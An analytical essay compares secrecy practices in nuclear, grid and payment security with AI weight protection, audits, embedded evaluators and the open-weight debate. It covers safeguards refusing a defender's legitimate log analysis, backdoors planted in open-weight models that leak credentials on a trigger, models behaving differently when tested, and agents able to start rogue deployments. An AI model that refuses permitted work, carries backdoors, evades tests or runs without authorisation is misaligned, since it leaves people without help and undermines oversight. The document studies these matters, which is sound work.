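A US nuclear plant publishes much of its reactor design in its licence application but keeps its defences secret. Since 1980 the law has protected Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but must be guarded almost as carefully as classified information. It includes the full security plan, drawings that show the alarms, and how many guards would respond to an attack and where they would go. To read it, a person must have a need to know, pass an FBI fingerprint check and be judged trustworthy. Unlike the grid documents, this information has no five-year limit and stays protected for as long as it meets the definition.

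The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that some secret information will leak anyway. Its rules require plants to defend against attackers helped by an insider, who might pass on information, switch off alarms or join in the violence. Plants therefore screen workers much more thoroughly than grid operators do. Before someone can work unescorted, the plant checks their identity and their employment, credit and criminal history, assesses them psychologically, and tests them for drugs and alcohol, with random tests afterwards.

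Under behavioural observation, everyone with such access must also report worrying changes in a colleague, such as sudden debts or threats. This can catch someone who was honest when hired. It depends on employees reporting one another and managers taking the reports seriously.

The two-person rule means that nobody may be alone with something dangerous, so a saboteur needs an accomplice or must act in front of a witness. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear plants don't use it all the time, but if there is a credible threat to the site, the NRC requires them to keep two people within sight of each other in vital areas. The second person is useful only if they understand the work well enough to notice sabotage, just as a second approver for access to model weights has to read the request.

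At least once every three years, each plant's guards must also defend it against a mock attack. Trained attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach a set of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core. They plan the attack using detailed knowledge of the site, including facts that only an insider could supply. The exercise applies Kerckhoffs's principle to a building, since the guards must stop attackers who already know the layout.

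Passing a mock attack is weaker evidence of security than it might seem. A plant whose defence failed against one attack in ten would still pass two exercises in a row 81% of the time. The defenders can also prepare. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a test in 2003. Also in 2004, the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to run the mock attackers at all US nuclear power plants. Wackenhut supplied the guards at nearly half of those plants, so it had an obvious reason not to embarrass them.

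Some of these requirements may soon change. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. But Congress wrote the three-year cycle of mock attacks into law in 2005, so the commission can't abolish it alone.

### Payment keys

When someone pays with a chip card, the card uses a secret key to calculate a code for that transaction, and the bank checks the code. The specification and the main ciphers are public. The bank derives each card's key from a master key and the card number:

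$$K_{\text{card}} = f(K_{\text{master}}, \text{card number})$$

A thief who extracts one card's key can imitate that card until the bank cancels it, but can't derive the master key from that key.

Banks keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that performs calculations with the key and never releases it. If someone opens the case, a good module erases its keys. Independent laboratories test the modules against published standards.

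At some point, people have to load the key or make a backup. Split knowledge ensures that none of them learns it. Suppose three employees each hold a random string of bits, and the module combines them with $\oplus$, the bit-flipping operation from the TETRA attacks:

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2 \oplus K_3$$

With strings of 1010, 0110 and 0101, the key is 1001. If the first two employees conspire, they can combine their strings to get 1100, but the third string could be any of 16, and each would produce a different key, so they learn nothing about the key. Cutting a 128-bit key into two halves would be far worse, because either employee would have to try only $2^{64}$ possibilities instead of $2^{128}$.

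A module can still leak secrets through its answers. In 2003 Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński of the University of Cambridge described an attack on modules that check customers' PINs. In a common method, the module encrypted the account number and converted the result to decimal digits using a small table, which the bank's software could supply. A dishonest programmer could substitute a table that turned every 7 into a 1 and everything else into a 0, then ask whether the PIN was 0000. A yes meant the real PIN contained no 7. Ten such questions reveal which digits are in the PIN, and a few more reveal their order. A refined version took about 15 questions on average, compared with 5,000 for ordinary guessing. Neither version required extracting the key from the module. Carlini and colleagues later used the same general approach on OpenAI's API.

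The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard sets the rules for businesses that handle card data. It requires split knowledge when people handle cryptographic keys in readable form, screening of employees with access to card data, and written agreements with suppliers. The last requirements of its current generation became mandatory on 31 March 2025. The card networks enforce the standard by contract. The largest merchants need an outside assessment every year, while smaller ones can usually assess themselves.

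A company can pass a security assessment and still be breached. Target, the US retailer, passed one in September 2013, two months before thieves began stealing about 40 million customers' card details. The thieves got in with a refrigeration contractor's password.

Payment companies use some obscurity. Banks don't announce which combination of amount, shop and time of day will trigger a fraud check, because criminals would stay just below the threshold. If criminals do learn the threshold, the bank can change it overnight, and it still has the cryptographic key and can block the card.

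### How the sectors compare with AI

The AI column describes the usual practice, with legal duties where there are any.

| | Electricity (US) | Nuclear power (US) | Payments | Closed AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Detailed designs and weaknesses | Security plans, alarm and guard details | Keys, PINs, fraud thresholds | Weights, methods, parts of the safeguards |
| Who may inspect it | Regulators; outsiders who show a need and sign an agreement | The NRC; people with a need who pass checks | Assessors see the controls but not the keys | Mostly evaluators the developer chooses; EU regulators can demand access to a model |
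| How insiders are checked | Identity and criminal record, quarterly access reviews | The same checks plus psychology, credit, drugs and observation by colleagues | Screening before hiring, split knowledge | The company decides; the EU code asks for background checks |
| How suppliers are bound | Through the utility's plan and contracts | Contractors on site pass the same checks as staff | Written agreements and yearly reviews | Mostly private contracts |
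| How a lost secret is replaced | New passwords; changing the layout is slow and expensive | New codes, patrols and guard positions; the buildings stay | New keys and cards | New passwords and classifiers; no replacement makes stolen weights useless |
| Who is told of a breach | NERC's information centre and the US cyber agency, within an hour for serious cases | The NRC, within minutes or hours | Card networks and banks; often customers, under state law | EU regulators; California only in narrow cases |

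### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU comes closest to regulating weights the way other sectors regulate their secrets. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They should also keep a register of every place that holds the weights, use encryption, check the backgrounds of people who could access the weights, and have mock attackers test their security frequently.

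A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. The code lets each developer choose its own security goal, whereas NERC's rules for the electric grid require power companies to end a departing employee's remote access to the more important control systems within 24 hours.

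California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing mediocre security. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a quiet theft by a foreign government would have no duty under that provision to tell the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

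A US export rule of January 2025 would have restricted sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad and set security conditions for foreign data centres that stored them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

### What carries over to AI

Payment security depends on being able to replace a stolen key, though replacing one can be expensive. In December 2018 employees of Postbank, a South African state bank, printed its master key on paper. Thieves used it to take more than $3 million, and the bank had to replace about 12 million cards at an estimated cost of $58 million, according to internal documents that South Africa's *Sunday Times* obtained in 2020. New cards make the stolen key worthless. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, not much more than replacing the cards, but training a new model would not stop thieves from using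 a stolen one.

The nuclear rules on documents don't fit weights well either. A terrorist with a complete set of drawings still has to get people and explosives past the guards at a particular site. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model anywhere. Rules like FERC's make more sense for documents that outsiders have a reason to read, such as a detailed report on how testers broke a safeguard. Hardly anyone outside a developer needs a copy of the weights, so a long procedure for deciding who may receive one would mostly create more copies.

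Insider screening should transfer better to AI companies, partly because it could cover so few people. RAND's suggested limits on each kind of access to weights add up to 170 people at most, and a company spending billions on computing could afford nuclear-style checks for that many employees. The continuing checks matter more than screening at hiring, which would miss someone with a clean record who later becomes a threat. However, managers at a research company could misuse behavioural observation by treating an employee's criticism of safety practices as a warning sign.

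Some of the supplier rules would also help AI companies. NERC's rule that each person's access must be authorised according to need might have stopped the contractor who reached Claude Mythos Preview, if Anthropic had applied it separately to each model. If vendors had been required to report their own breaches, AI companies would have learned earlier what Mercor lost, provided Mercor itself knew what had been taken.

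Mock attacks by informed attackers may be the most useful practice to copy. A developer could give a hired team its network diagrams and an ordinary employee's account, then ask it to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. The exercise would test the limits on outgoing data as well as the passwords. It should continue after the first alarm. When Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business software, the company cut off access the same day, which was sensible but meant nobody learned how much further the intruders could have gone. As at nuclear plants, the attackers should answer to someone other than the people they are testing, and the security staff on duty shouldn't know the plan.

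## What does secrecy cost the people who test, audit and defend?

Mock attackers at a US nuclear plant work from detailed knowledge of the site. Outside testers of closed AI models have usually had much less to go on. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents. They argue that rigorous audits need more. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe three other kinds:

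- Grey-box: the auditor sees the model's answers and some internal information, such as token probabilities.
- De facto white-box: the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface, but can't copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box: the auditor sees the training data, code, internal test results and plans for deployment.

De facto white-box access matters most for closed models because it lets an auditor examine the weights without creating another copy that somebody could steal.

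### What questions and answers can't show

A black-box tester can prove that a model fails by finding one bad answer, but can't prove that it never fails. If a model fails on about 0.03% of requests, 10,000 random tests still have a 5% chance of finding no failures. A model that passes them all could therefore still fail about 3,000 times a day on a service that handles ten million requests daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but attackers look for unusual requests. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a one in 209,000 chance of finding the right one.

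Casper and colleagues also point out that a black-box tester can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester may not know whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. This matters if someone steals the weights, because they don't include the filter.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that refusal training has hidden. An auditor trains the model on a few harmful examples and checks whether it then answers questions it used to refuse, which would show that it already had the knowledge. Auditors can also study a model's internal numbers. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor checks whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Comparing answers can expose this habit but can't rule it out. If a classifier can't predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers,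 the auditor has better evidence that the model doesn't use that information. The evidence is imperfect because a better classifier might succeed.

Their argument that attacks using gradients are stronger and more efficient is weaker now. Much of their evidence came from image models, and Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that such attacks were still unreliable against language models. Their arguments about fine-tuning and separate components don't depend on these attacks.

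*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, and it carries less risk of a leak than deeper access does. An auditor who read only the design documents might miss a failure that a few hundred questions to the system would have exposed.

Outsiders with no special arrangement have to rely on what companies publish. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A high score means a company disclosed a lot, but doesn't show that its model is safe.

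### Why the final version is too late

Until recently, evaluators often received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A tester who sees only the model can't check those procedures. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

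Evaluators have gained some access since 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which a model runs without its developer's permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This conclusion depends on what the agents can reach inside each company, which METR could not have learned by questioning a public chatbot.

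The companies still had to agree to take part. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and one of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. Anyone can test a model with published weights without the developer's permission.

### Ways to inspect without publishing

Developers can let outsiders examine a secret without making it public. The table shows how far each practice had progressed by late November 2026.

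| Practice | What the outsider gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programmes | Free or cheaper queries, usually black-box | Exist, at the developer's discretion |
| Bug bounties | Payment for reporting flaws within a scope that the company sets | Exist |
| Coordinated disclosure | A chance to publish a flaw after giving the developer time to fix it | An established custom in security, still developing in AI |
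| Legal safe harbours | Protection from lawsuits and bans for good-faith research | Partial |
| Secure on-site inspection | Deep access on the developer's premises | Routine in nuclear inspections, just beginning in AI |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Started at Anthropic; a more limited first phase agreed at OpenAI |
| Audits required by law | An outside check that the developer can't decline | Due to begin in Illinois in 2028 |

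A researcher who tests a safeguard behaves much like someone trying to misuse the model, and a company may ban both. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours, in which developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or banning a researcher, and it's unclear whether it covers someone who tests a model for biased or dangerous answers.

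Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer responding. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but had not received a reply by the time CBS News covered the case. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem quickly, the copies people had already downloaded would not have changed.

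Casper and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors deeper access safely. In one, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. In the other, the auditor works at the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. The mock model is probably safer, but an on-site auditor can immediately investigate anything strange.

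### Embedded evaluators and their contracts

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive.

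On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is voluntary and sets a lower standard than the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the pledge may still lead to more access.

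Evaluators who can see everything but publish little would leave the public dependent on the company's word. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

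The companies have reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator could carry one company's methods to another. One proposal reported by Reuters would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But the companies already take a similar risk with their own staff. Casper and colleagues note that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

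Redactions are harder to settle because a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, the computing power used in a training run would interest a rival, but an evaluator may need that figure to judge how quickly a model's abilities are growing. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for resolving disputes over auditors' requests for access. A similar process could cover redactions, with a neutral person reading the disputed passage and deciding whether the public needs it. Without such a process, the company alone decides what counts as confidential.

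Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Wackenhut had a similar conflict when it supplied both the guards and the mock attackers at nuclear plants. If METR examined the same questions as Accenture, its findings would be a useful comparison.

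Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If employees think such conversations could get them fired, even an evaluator with a staff badge may learn very little.

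Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims and report publicly. This would make the results easier to judge. For instance, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every internal agent. An evaluator could then look for an unmonitored agent and publish whether it found one, usually without revealing how the monitoring works.

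### The defenders whom the safeguards refused

Secrecy and control can also hinder people defending their own systems. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

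The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis let the team reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also avoided sharing the attack data, and the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, with other companies.

The case shows that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when he most needs help. Developers could easily miss this if they looked only at average refusal rates. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but even if cyber safeguards had a similar rate, they could refuse someone whose job is reading malicious code much more often.

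The Hugging Face episode is much weaker evidence that defenders in general need open weights. Hugging Face had the hardware and experts to run a large model at short notice, which a small hospital would not have. Its business also depends on sharing open models, so it had reasons to try one and publicise the result. Nobody has published how many other security teams received help from a closed model that week, or how many were refused. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommended having a model ready to run in-house before an attack.

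A vetted account might have solved part of the problem. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have had a less restricted OpenAI model to use when Anthropic's refused. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, argues on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. The intrusion lasted only about four days, which supports his argument. Vetting also doesn't keep sensitive data in-house, so some organisations would want their own model even if closed models never refused them.

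OpenAI's own closed models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so the case doesn't show that open weights helped the attacker. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. Hugging Face initially didn't know whether the intrusion came from a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. However, open models do help other attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes the criticism that Hugging Face is also a major source of models with no safeguards.

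A fairer test would compare a public closed model, a closed model with vetted access and an open-weight model on the same attack logs. Researchers could measure how often each model refused, how accurately it reconstructed the attack, and how long a defender needed to get the model working.

### The dispute over open weights

The debate over openness had already begun when Hugging Face revealed which models had refused. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best US models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US companies responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Early reports listed more than 70 companies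 as signatories, and over 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open-source software has shown "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also admit that developers lose control of published weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

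In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei agrees that open models help competition and give customers more control. He opposes a ban on US businesses using Chinese open models, partly because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses. He disagrees mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

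The two sides disagree less than they appeared to in public. The signatories don't claim that every model is safe to publish, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. They differ on who should have to produce evidence. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions", while Amodei wants developers to test a model before anyone decides whether publishing it is safe. His position is stronger for models that might help with biological weapons, because nobody can recall published weights if a later test shows the model is dangerous. A long approval process for ordinary models would mostly burden small developers, which favors the signatories' position there, although Amodei would exempt less capable models anyway.

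*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, with several tiers of release based on a risk assessment. For example, a developer might first share a model with vetted researchers and publish the weights only if they found no serious danger. Someone would have to set the thresholds, and there are no commonly adopted standards for when to release an advanced model.

Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter, were more cautious in a joint paper in October. They write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on what the model can do, how people use it and what safeguards surround it. That is true of a bank that runs an open model behind its own filters. But according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they also say that the original provider can no longer enforce its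 safeguards everywhere. Openness therefore matters less for a company choosing a model for its own use than for a government worried about who else can download it.

### Do many eyes make a model safer?

Supporters of open-source software say that the more people inspect code, the more bugs they find. Hall and colleagues cite an objection that this depends on incentives, because the people who benefit from open software don't have a matching incentive to improve it. If a thousand companies use a free program, each may hope that another will check it.

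Extra reviewers help less with a model, since they can't find a flaw by reading its weights. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran in a programming tool, the trigger caused it to leak the project's credentials. The researchers warned that almost nothing companies use today would detect the backdoor. In another experiment, described by Help Net Security, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would be about 1.4 million numbers in a model with seven billion parameters.

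Developers who release open weights usually don't publish the training data, so open weights are closer to a finished program than to its source code. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded file matches the one the developer published. This catches tampering after publication, but it can't reveal a backdoor already in the original.

Outside researchers can still learn a lot from open weights. Zou and colleagues developed their jailbreaks on open models before trying them on closed ones, and Carlini's group used open models to check its method for measuring a model's hidden width. Without published weights, both groups would have had more trouble confirming that their methods worked. Developers of closed models benefit from this research too.

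Repair is the hardest part. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its makers correct the code and users install the update because the flaw puts them at risk. Some flaws in models also put the user at risk, so a company whose open-weight assistant leaks passwords has good reason to install a better version or add a filter to the old one. In these cases, having many people look for flaws can help, even if retraining the model takes longer than correcting a line of code.

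Someone who wants a model's help making a weapon has no incentive to install a fix that prevents it, and he can keep the old copy. If 99% of a million users switch to a safer version, the remaining 10,000 will include anyone who preferred the dangerous one. The developer of a hosted model can change the version for everyone at once, but outsiders then need some way to check that the change worked.
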